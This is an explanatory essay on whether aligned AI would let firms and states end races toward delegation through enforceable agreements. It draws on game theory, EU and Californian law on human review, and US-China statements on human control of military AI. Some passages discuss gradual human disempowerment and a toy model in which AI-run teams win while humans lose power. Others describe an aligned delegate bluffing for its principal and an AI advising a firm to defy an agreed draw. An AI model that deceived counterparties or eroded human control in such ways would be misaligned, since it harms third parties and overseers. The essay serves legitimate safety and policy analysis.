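# Whether aligned AI would let firms and states end races through enforceable agreements

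## The claim that aligned AI would make races solvable by agreement

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues contrasted it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with the abrupt AI takeover that AI safety researchers discuss more often. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the argument as a position paper the same year. People influence large institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by doing the work those institutions need to keep running. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he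 said. People lose that protection once AI does the work instead.

A natural answer is that aligned AI would prevent all this. An AI system is aligned, in the sense of intent alignment, if it tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. Its wishes need not be wise or good for anyone else, so an aligned AI working for a tobacco company helps to sell cigarettes. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee intent alignment, but most people in the dispute assume it for the sake of argument and ask what could still go wrong.

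Delegation means handing a decision, or the real power over it, to an AI system. Suppose two insurers use equally capable, fully aligned AI to assess claims. At one, an employee reads every file before the company pays or refuses. The other lets the AI decide alone, so it settles claims in minutes, employs fewer people and charges less, and customers move to it. The slower company's board may value human review, and may even be right that the whole industry will regret losing it, but the company still handles fewer claims every year. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms in general will lose ground if they keep strict human oversight while others cede control to AI.

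Neither insurer's AI has malfunctioned. If both boards would rather keep human review, provided the other does too, they are in a collective action problem, where each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all. They are also in a race, because each gives up caution expecting its rival to do the same. Duvenaud's own example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know what they are making, yet giving every producer an aligned AI would not change what the market rewards.

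Some delegation is an improvement, though. Duvenaud expects that once machines perform surgery better than surgeons do, putting a human in charge will look like bringing a child to work and letting the child operate. If patients do better, there is no race to stop, because a race requires competitors to give up something they would rather have kept.

### The chain from alignment to agreement

The insurers could escape if both bound themselves to a delegation limit, a rule that keeps a stated kind or share of decisions in human hands. The limit would have to be part of an enforceable agreement: one whose breach is likely enough to be found, and costly enough when found, that keeping it pays. In the simplest case a party keeps its word when

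p × L > G

where G is what it gains by cheating, p is the chance that the others find out, and L is what it loses if they do. Say that an insurer can earn an extra 10 million by quietly dropping human review. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the penalty has to exceed 50 million. Raise the chance to four in five and anything above 12.5 million will do.

The optimistic claim is that aligned AI would bring agreements like this within reach of competitors who cannot manage them now. It runs as a chain:

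1. Aligned AI lowers the cost of bargaining, makes promises believable and makes compliance visible.
2. Competitors can therefore agree to keep humans in charge.
3. The pressure to delegate therefore goes away.

The first link combines several predictions. Bargaining takes time and expertise, and an AI delegate (an AI system that negotiates or acts for one principal) could work through thousands of possible terms overnight. Experiments on how AI systems negotiate can test whether it would reach good terms.

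Believable promises are harder to supply because parties often face a commitment problem, meaning they will later gain by breaking their promises. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, described a hopeful answer in which rival powers would design an AI that all of them could inspect. Once satisfied that its goal really is to enforce their deal, they would leave enforcement to it, even if one of them later grew much stronger than the rest. This AI would raise L in the formula. It would also hold a great deal of power, and the proposal depends on whether inspection can establish what a very capable system will do.

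Making compliance visible requires verification, the methods parties use to find out whether the others are complying. AI could read far more records than any team of human inspectors, which would raise p, the probability of detecting a violation, but it can only read what the parties let it see.

The remaining steps in the argument are political. Easy bargaining makes many agreements possible, including ones that divide up a market and do nothing for human control, so somebody has to want agreements that protect it. The agreement must also cover the competitors who matter, or the pressure to delegate will remain. Duvenaud worries that competition operates on many levels at once. Two insurers might agree and then face a foreign rival whose government is competing with theirs.

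### The dispute over whether alignment is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that gradual disempowerment would be an existential danger if each AI were aligned with its user at little extra cost. He expects people to ask their AIs where a proposed way of running a company or country would lead, and to choose another if every human would lose power. Shareholders, board members and officials have selfish reasons to ask. He finds it hard to believe that they would put an AI in charge of their organisation without keeping any say over it.

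Most of Greenblatt's argument does not rely on agreements, because he expects ordinary self-interest to keep some humans in control even where coordination fails. He allows that problems which do require coordination might be harder to solve. He also thinks that power could end up in very few hands, and that wars during a fast technological transition could kill a large part of humanity. He doubts only that humans as a whole would lose control to AI that does what they ask.

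Tom Davidson, who studies the risk that a small group might use AI to stage a coup, reached a similar view in what he calls rough notes. He thinks the most convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either assume misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. Without misalignment, he doubts that the people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so viciously that they all lose, because there are only a few dozen of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI would warn them and help them coordinate. He guesses that disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also questions the aim of keeping decisions in human hands, since humans can be selfish and incompetent, and thinks that refusing to hand over control to an AI known to be aligned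 could be a grave mistake.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, disagrees about who is in control, because he expects most powerful AI to serve companies and states, whose interests can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. Duvenaud adds that governments may not let citizens have AI that is fully on their side, because it could organise very effective opposition. Another co-author replied to Davidson that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they get a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, because those who decline may not keep enough power to matter later.

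Defenders of the paper also offered a toy model. Teams A and B, each made up of humans and AIs, compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. The humans in A tell their AIs to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in B tell theirs to do the same, on condition that the humans stay in charge. This condition handicaps B, so A survives, but its humans are no longer in power.

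Greenblatt thinks that the handicap all but disappears if alignment is solved. B's AI can seek power just as A's does, spend a tiny share of its resources on keeping its humans alive, and defer to them later about how to use the winnings. B then wins almost half the time. For the case in which alignment is not solved, he gives a rough calculation. Let B's lead over A lie anywhere between minus three and plus three months, all values equally likely, and let B spend one month on safety work that has an even chance of succeeding. B stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which covers two of the six months in the range, and in half of those cases the work succeeds:

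2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

B's chance has fallen from one half to one sixth, which is a serious loss, but Greenblatt attributes it to the failure to align AI and thinks B's caution puts it at a disadvantage only once. Those who disagree with him expect the disadvantage to recur. Even a perfectly aligned system is risky to use until somebody has shown that it is aligned. Showing this may be very expensive, and a competitor who skips it gains an advantage every time.

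The need for an agreement depends largely on whether caution delays a competitor once or with every new system. A competitor with a decent lead can absorb a single delay of a month on its own. If every new system brings another delay, even a careful competitor eventually falls behind unless a rule slows its rivals too.

### Whether collective action gets easier or harder

Duvenaud conceded that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper did not directly address. He claims only that even fully aligned personal AI representatives will not *necessarily* solve important collective action problems in people's favour, and he is not certain of that. He sees the empirical crux as whether such problems get easier or harder to solve "as everyone gets smarter together".

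He gives the example of several local polities in a literal arms race, each with its own AI diplomat that is at least as capable as a human across the board. The diplomats might find terms for ending the race that human negotiators would have missed. They might also start a precommitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself to a demand before the other can. Suppose that peace would save two polities 100 million between them, and that each irrevocably instructs its diplomat to refuse any share below 60 million. The demands add up to 120 million, so the arms race continues, although an even split would have left both better off. A more capable diplomat sees this danger sooner, but it also sees sooner what its side would gain by committing first.

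Duvenaud also worries that less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that it would eventually disempower their side. This problem comes from the gap in sophistication between the diplomats. If everyone gets smarter but the gap remains, the weaker side still cannot tell a fair treaty from a trap, and refusing may be sensible. An agreement would therefore depend on how evenly the parties share the gains in capability, which "smarter together" leaves out.

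In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that aligned AI would help people see what is happening and coordinate, but would also put more optimisation behind whatever markets and states already reward. He thinks it is unclear which effect would win in the long run. He points to the world wars, when people could see war coming but made things worse by trying to prevent it. This shows that foresight is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about AI, since the governments of 1914 had no treaty enforcer that all of them could inspect.

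Even if coordination does become easier, it may happen too late. Humans now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. Duvenaud expects their influence to shrink as the ability to coordinate grows, so by the time a good agreement is possible, humans might not have much say in its terms. The outcome also depends on how much people must give up to coordinate, which Duvenaud calls the tax for coordinating. If it is low, "we might be fine", but if it is high, people might knowingly walk into the trap. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, recorded on 21 August 2025, Duvenaud puts the probability that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. That figure covers every route to disaster, so it isn't an estimate of how likely aligned AI is to fail to produce an agreement.

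### What an agreement would have to get through

Suppose the two insurers try to reach an agreement. They first have to work out what kind of problem they have, because a pact will not help if one of them simply prefers automation, and bargaining can fail for reasons that need different remedies. Then they have to define human review in a way that excludes an employee who approves 900 files a day without opening them. They have to negotiate how much review each will keep and who bears the cost, perhaps through AI delegates with unequal advantages. Each must then verify that the other's reviewers really make the decisions, without either company handing over customer files or business secrets. Finally, somebody must enforce the penalty against a company that breaks the agreement, which may by then be the larger of the two.

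A third insurer may become a holdout, staying outside the agreement to profit from the others' restraint or to get better terms. Unless the agreement can include holdouts or reduce their advantage, it only moves the business elsewhere. The parties will also have to update their rule as AI changes, because a limit written for systems that assess claims may miss later ones that design the policies and choose the customers. Throughout, the directors have to control what the agreement says. If their AI delegates drafted it and nobody on either board can explain what it commits them to, the directors have also handed over the decision about what to delegate.

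The agreements also have to protect third parties. To a policyholder, two competing insurers have agreed to keep their costs up, which is very close to what competition authorities prosecute as a cartel.

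## Working out which problem the competitors face

Before the two insurers draft an agreement, each should ask whether it would keep human review if it were certain the other would. An insurer that would still drop review needs a reason not to, such as a penalty, while one that would keep it needs only assurance that its rival will too.

Suppose that an insurer earns the following, in units of 10 million a year:

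| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep review** | 3 | 1 |
| **Drop review** | 4 | 2 |

An insurer earns 1 more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. So both drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the answer. An insurer gains 1 by dropping review alone, so with a chance of discovery p and a penalty F, the earlier condition for keeping an agreement becomes

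pF > 1

so F has to exceed 2 if the chance of discovery is one half, and 10 if it is one in ten. The condition is the same when the rival has already dropped review, because the choice is then between 1 and 2 − pF.

The insurers might also manage without a penalty, since they meet every year. Say that each keeps review for as long as the other does, and drops it for good after a breach. A cheat earns 4 once and 2 in every later year, while a faithful insurer goes on earning 3. Write δ for the weight an insurer gives to next year's earnings relative to this year's. Keeping review pays when

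3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

which comes to δ ≥ 0.5. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.91 and passes easily.

This assumes that the rival notices a breach within the year. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI firms that agree to pace themselves, assumes instead that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which gives it more incentive to break the agreement. Delay has a similar effect in the insurers' case. If a breach stays hidden for a second year, the cheating insurer earns 4 twice, and the weight needed to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

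The size of the prize matters even more. If the only insurer to drop review earns 20 instead of 4, perhaps because it captures most of the market, pF has to exceed 17. The penalty must then be above 34 when the chance of discovery is one half, and above 170 when it is one in ten. The weight on the future has to reach 17/18, or about 0.94, and the company that discounts at 10 per cent no longer meets that threshold. A penalty that is too small may also deter only the second insurer from cheating. If discovery is certain and the penalty is 10, the first insurer to drop review still ends up with 10, but its rival would go from 1 to −8 by following.

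A competitor that wins decisively faces no later punishment from its rival. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. The prospect of retaliation deters neither, however long they expect to live in the same town, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Only a sheriff could enforce an agreement between them to leave each other alone.

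### When reassurance would be enough

Suppose one number in the original table changes, so that an insurer that drops review alone earns 2.5 because customers who can still find a human reviewer elsewhere distrust it. Each insurer then does best by keeping review if the other keeps it, and by dropping it if the other drops it. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Neither insurer wants to cheat, so they need no penalty, but each has to be fairly confident that the other will keep review. If q is the chance that the rival keeps review, keeping it is worth 1 + 2q and dropping it is worth 2 + 0.5q, so an insurer keeps review only if q is above two thirds. If q is 60 per cent, the insurer drops review even though it would prefer that both kept it.

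Fearon thinks talking should solve this easily, and finds it far-fetched that two states would fail if coordination were their only problem. The insurers' payoffs are a reason for a little more caution. An insurer that has decided to drop review earns 2.5 if its rival keeps it and 2 if its rival drops it, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. The promise alone therefore doesn't prove much, and evidence would be more convincing. An assurance game is the easiest kind for aligned AI to help with, because reliable verification may be all the parties lack.

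People disagree about which of the two games AI developers are playing. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the opponent does. The paper disputes this assumption, arguing that racing sacrifices safety for speed, makes the opponent more likely to race too, and may bring smaller benefits than its advocates believe. If so, racing is against a country's own interest, and the parties need reassurance and better forecasts more than penalties.

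But competitors act on what they believe the payoffs are. A board convinced that the prize is 20 will drop review even if the true figure is 2.5. Before any negotiation starts, aligned AI could give each board an honest estimate of what it would gain from winning, though that estimate might turn out to be 20.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their attitude to risk explained less. These results come from exploratory analyses and are consistent with both an assurance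 game, in which people choose unsafe development when they lose confidence in the other player, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which they do so to punish a breach. Choices in the first round also predicted later ones, which suggests that an early unsafe move is hard to undo.

The AI company Anthropic unilaterally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more capable models, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

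An insurer that is the only one to keep review earns 1, the worst possible result, in both versions of the game, so a promise that binds only one party hurts that party in either version. Anthropic's change therefore does not show which game the AI companies are in. A company that badly wanted everyone to pause, but doubted that the others would, might have made the same change. To tell the games apart, one would have to see what the company did once it had good evidence that its rivals were pausing too.

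### Dividing what restraint saves

Two insurers that both want an agreement can still fail to settle its terms. Together they earn 6 if both keep review and 4 if both drop it, so an agreement to keep it gives them a gain of 2 to share. If one handles more complicated claims, review costs it more, and it will ask for a lower quota. Its rival will answer that equal quotas are the only fair rule. Equal quotas and equal costs both sound fair, but they divide the gain differently.

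Tom Davidson expects leaders to coordinate. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that cooperation usually leaves the parties bargaining over its proceeds, and that there is no clearly correct way to split them.

Fearon shows how wide the range of acceptable bargains can be in such a dispute. Two states are bargaining over 100 dollars. Either can instead go to war, which costs each state 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the full 100. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so any whole-dollar split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting. The costs of war create this range of possible bargains but do not determine which one the states reach.

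The stakes are much larger in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would be left with 1. The essay gives both powers logarithmic utility, which means that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble then has an expected utility of

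½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = 2

which is the utility of 10², or 100 units held for certain. An even split would give each power 5,000. Both should therefore much prefer the split, and together they would have 9,800 units to divide after receiving the minimum that each would accept.

That result depends mostly on the assumption about risk. A power with square-root utility, which implies less aversion to risk, would value the same gamble at about 2,550 units. A risk-neutral power, which cares only about the average outcome, would value it at 5,000 and gain nothing from the split. The result also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the gamble would be worth 1,000 even with logarithmic utility.

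The powers must also agree roughly about the odds. If both think they are likely to win, each compares 5,000 units with a gamble that looks better to it than it really is. How much optimism an even split can survive depends again on the attitude to risk:

| Attitude to risk | Value of an even gamble | An even split fails if each puts its own odds above |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 100 | about 92.5% |
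| Square-root utility | about 2,550 | about 70% |
| Risk-neutral | about 5,000 | about 50% |

It is hard to say which row describes a government. Leaders who fear losing everything may belong in the first, but a leader who thinks second place is as bad as last would place little value on getting half. The calculation also leaves out any expense or danger from racing, either of which would give even risk-neutral powers a reason to settle, as in Fearon's example.

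Forethought also concludes that the expected surplus shrinks as the parties wait, because news about who is ahead tends to push the odds away from even. The surplus is 98 per cent of all resources at even odds, 60 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and 8.8 per cent when it has a 99 per cent chance. The weaker side has more reason to hurry. The stronger side may hold out for a bigger share, which the weaker side can offer and still gain while the surplus is large.

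None of this determines what the shares should be. At even odds, both powers would accept any split from 1–99 to 99–1. AI delegates could find trades that increase the total, but each would still work for a principal that wants the larger share.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

If there is almost always a bargain that both sides prefer to a damaging fight, it is strange that rational parties ever fight. Fearon argues that many familiar explanations of war, such as the absence of a world government or a state's belief that it will gain from fighting, don't show why the sides fail to reach that bargain. He finds two explanations convincing. The parties may hide what they know, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

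Private information can make the range of bargains seem to vanish. In the 100-dollar example, if each state is sure it would win, each expects 80 dollars from war and refuses anything less. The range closes even without certainty, as soon as each state puts its own chances above 70 per cent.

Two rival states could share what they know, and if both were honest they would find bargains they had missed. But a state gets better terms by seeming strong, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If one announcement reliably earned a better offer, every state would make it, and the listener would learn nothing from it. Sometimes a state has to hide its strength instead. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason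 to believe a boast about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them stop it.

Analysts who have the same facts sometimes reach different conclusions because the question is difficult, and better AI analysts on both sides should bring their estimates closer together. Disagreements caused by secrets are harder to resolve. An AI that both sides trusted could read each side's secret files and report only the odds. But an aligned delegate that works for one side will bluff if its principal wants it to, probably better than a human diplomat would.

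*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts that his conditions are necessary for conflict but denies that they are sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Insurers that keep secrets from each other therefore know one way their talks could fail, but they cannot conclude that the talks will fail.

More information does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939. As the government learned more about Hitler's aims, it became more certain that he was an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy. Powell also notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of war, the two sides usually know each other's strength fairly well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they keep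 fighting.

In a race, knowing more about a rival can be dangerous in itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

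Take two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, and let each team choose the safety level that serves it best given what the other does. The model's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

- zero, if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own;
- 1/3, if each knows only its own;
- 5/12, if both know everything.

A team that knows nothing would raise its chance of winning only slightly by cutting safety, and would make its AI more dangerous if it won. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety. With full information and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead whenever the lead is below 1, so a lead of 0.25 means a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

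In some conditions, openness is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is about 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they know every team's, though it is lowest, at 50 per cent, if they know no team's capability, including their own. The paper adds that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

Sharing information helps Fearon's states because they can strike a bargain once they know the odds. It often hurts the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can only decide how much risk to take. Those teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas an insurer checking an agreement needs to know whether its rival's employees really review the files. Aligned AI could reveal both kinds of information. The model gives competitors a reason to have terms ready before they reveal how close the race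 is, and to design verification to show compliance and as little else as possible.

### When power is about to shift

Two parties that know everything about each other and agree on fair terms may still face a commitment problem if one of them is growing stronger. Powell shows that the outcome depends on how fast power shifts between them.

Suppose that a fight would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100, and that the side which is stronger today has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48. Its rival can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. Now let the rival grow until its own chance of winning is 60 per cent. It can then demand 48, the new value to it of fighting, which leaves 52 for the side that used to be stronger. Since 52 is more than 48, that side can afford to keep the peace. But if the rival's chance rises to 70 per cent, it can demand 56. That leaves 44, and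 the declining side does better by fighting today. (The example assumes that both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present.)

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails if power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the parties have to divide minus what each could get by fighting. Here the surplus is 100 − 48 − 32 = 20. A deal can hold if what the rival could get by fighting rises from 32 to 48, a shift of 16, but it breaks down if that value rises to 56, a shift of 24.

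Fearon explains that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He thinks this helps explain why German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and although it might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, nothing could have held it to that promise once it had grown.

AI could make this problem worse before it makes it better. If new systems can change the balance between two firms in months, the balance shifts more in each period, even if both firms' AIs are perfectly aligned. An insurer that expects its rival to automate everything next year has a reason to drop review this year. Faster AI progress therefore makes an agreement more valuable and, for the same reason, harder to keep.

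The parties can respond by slowing the shift or by making the promise binding. Forethought suggests that great powers might agree to grow in proportion, so that no single breach is decisive and each can punish small ones. Fearon mentions an older practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains so they had less reason to attack it. A firm with a new system could similarly give its competitor access to it. An AI enforcer might bind the growing party in advance, but it would have to stay out of that party's control after the balance changed.

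### A prize that cannot be shared

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and perhaps only one firm can be the first to build a decisive AI system. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle make war rational, but he doubts that it often does, because parties can pay each other, link one dispute to another or draw lots. Mafia families apparently drew lots to allocate construction contracts.

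Powell goes further and treats the indivisible prize as another commitment problem. Suppose two states have equal chances in a war over an indivisible territory worth 100, and the war would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting is worth 40 to each state, while tossing a coin for the territory is worth 50 to each because it destroys nothing. Both would therefore do better with the coin toss, even though they can't divide the territory. They don't use it because the loser of the toss can still go to war.

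Aligned AI could help by designing the side payments and running a draw that both parties trusted not to be rigged. After the draw, however, the losing firm's own AI could advise it to ignore the result and keep racing, and that would be sound advice unless doing so would hurt the firm.

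## Writing a limit on delegation

Once the two insurers know which problem they face, they need to draft a clause. A promise to "keep humans in charge" is almost impossible to break, because either company can point to a director who could in theory switch the AI off. For a breach to be possible, the clause has to name the decisions it covers, state what a person must do before each one takes effect, and require a record that would look different if nobody had done it.

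### The forms a limit can take

| Form | What it protects | What it costs | How to obey it in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decision: a human must authorise it | Human choice over a few grave matters | Speed, above all in an emergency | Sign whatever the AI proposes |
| Duty of human review | A check on many routine decisions | Reviewers' time | Give each reviewer more files than anyone can read |
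| Cap on the AI's share of decisions | A working body of human decision-makers | Higher costs across the whole business | Send people the trivial cases |
| Cap on the AI's spending authority | Control over large sums | Delay on large purchases | Split a purchase of 95,000 into ten of 9,500 |
| Minimum time for deliberation | Time for doubts and objections | Delay in every case | Leave the file unopened until the time is up |
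| Right of reversal | The people a decision affects | Appeals staff and reopened cases | Make appeals slow and tiresome |
| Proxy, such as a limit on computing power | Whatever the proxy really tracks | Harmless uses of the same resource | Delegate more to a smaller system |

Duvenaud argued that people are safer while institutions need them. Reserving a decision for humans does little to preserve that need, since a government whose AI does everything except sign the final order needs only one person to sign it. A cap on the AI's share of decisions does much more because the institution still depends on thousands of people, which is also why the cap is so expensive.

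The effect of a cap on delegation to AI depends on whether it counts decisions or money. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and may let AI decide 80 per cent of them. It gives its employees the 20,000 smallest claims, worth 200 each, and gives AI the rest, worth 5,000 on average. AI then decides 400 million of the 404 million at stake, or 99 per cent. If the cap limits the share of money instead, the insurer can give employees a few very large claims and leave nearly all the claims to AI. An effective cap would have to limit both the number of claims AI decides and their total value.

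A right of reversal only suits decisions that somebody can undo. A bank that refuses a loan today can grant it next week, but nobody can take back a missile strike, so a person has to make that decision beforehand. Limits on computing power, which some treaty drafts use, are easier to check than what happens inside an office. But they restrict how capable a system can become, and a bank could still hand over all its lending to a model far below any likely threshold.

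### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the best-known limit of this kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

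Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could try to escape it by having a clerk confirm every result. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities rules this out by requiring that the human involvement be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Courts have found it hard to tell whether a person played a meaningful part in a decision. Uber told Dutch judges that its staff had looked into suspected fraud before it closed several drivers' accounts. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic.

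A machine's output can also determine a decision before a human is involved. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. High-risk AI includes systems for judging people's creditworthiness and for dismissing workers. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires companies that use high-risk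 AI to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but a law amending the Act entered into force a few days earlier and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lenders and employers now have until 2 December 2027, and makers of products that contain high-risk AI have until 2 August 2028. The GDPR applies in the meantime, but it does not require anyone to design the system so that a reviewer can understand it.

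California's legislature passed a narrower limit in 2026, the No Robo Bosses Act. According to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, the bill would bar employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline an employee. If the employer relied mainly on an automated system, a person would have to "review and corroborate" the result. The bill would also entitle workers to learn that AI was used and to ask for the data behind the decision.

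A hurried manager might take "corroborate" to mean "agree". Drafters can make that misreading less likely by listing the evidence a reviewer must use, as they did in an earlier version of the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. That version would have required reviewers to use performance evaluations, personnel files, peer reviews and the employee's work, Law360 reported. Newsom shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected that the bill imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

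The 2025 version also carried a civil penalty of 500 dollars per violation, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's overview, *employment bills to watch in the next two weeks* (2025). If a proper review takes 100 dollars' worth of a manager's time, the penalty deters cheating only when the chance of getting caught is above one in five.

### What Xi agreed with two American presidents

States have put far less in writing. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. This was the simplest form of reserved decision, a single choice that belongs to people. The White House statement did not define control, and it was unclear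 whether further talks or action would follow.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Washington in September 2026. Afterwards both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The two leaders met again on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, described a much broader understanding on CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makews". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) He added that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions. According to a Reuters report on the interview in The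 Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said the agreement covered the launch of any "major military operation".

These descriptions would permit different things. If a president approves an offensive and an AI then picks and strikes a thousand targets without asking anyone, the narrower version allows it, because a human was involved in launching the major operation. If humans must be involved in *any* military decision, someone has to take part in choosing each target. Even then, "involved" is weaker than the "control" of 2024, since a person who watches the strikes on a screen is arguably involved in them.

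China's official account does not settle which version is right, because it does not mention military decisions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It also says that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy.

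Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, and all three governments published a joint declaration. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists its contents as dialogue on nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, more refined fuel and immunity for state officials. AI is not among them. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

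The White House published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on 20 November. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report updated on 21 November, there were still no details of what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

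Bessent may still have been right. Beijing's account also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) pointed out, although Trump said he and Xi had talked about trade. China may have omitted the military pledge for similar reasons, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into something firmer. Without an agreed text, neither government can show that the other has broken a commitment.

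### How review becomes a formality

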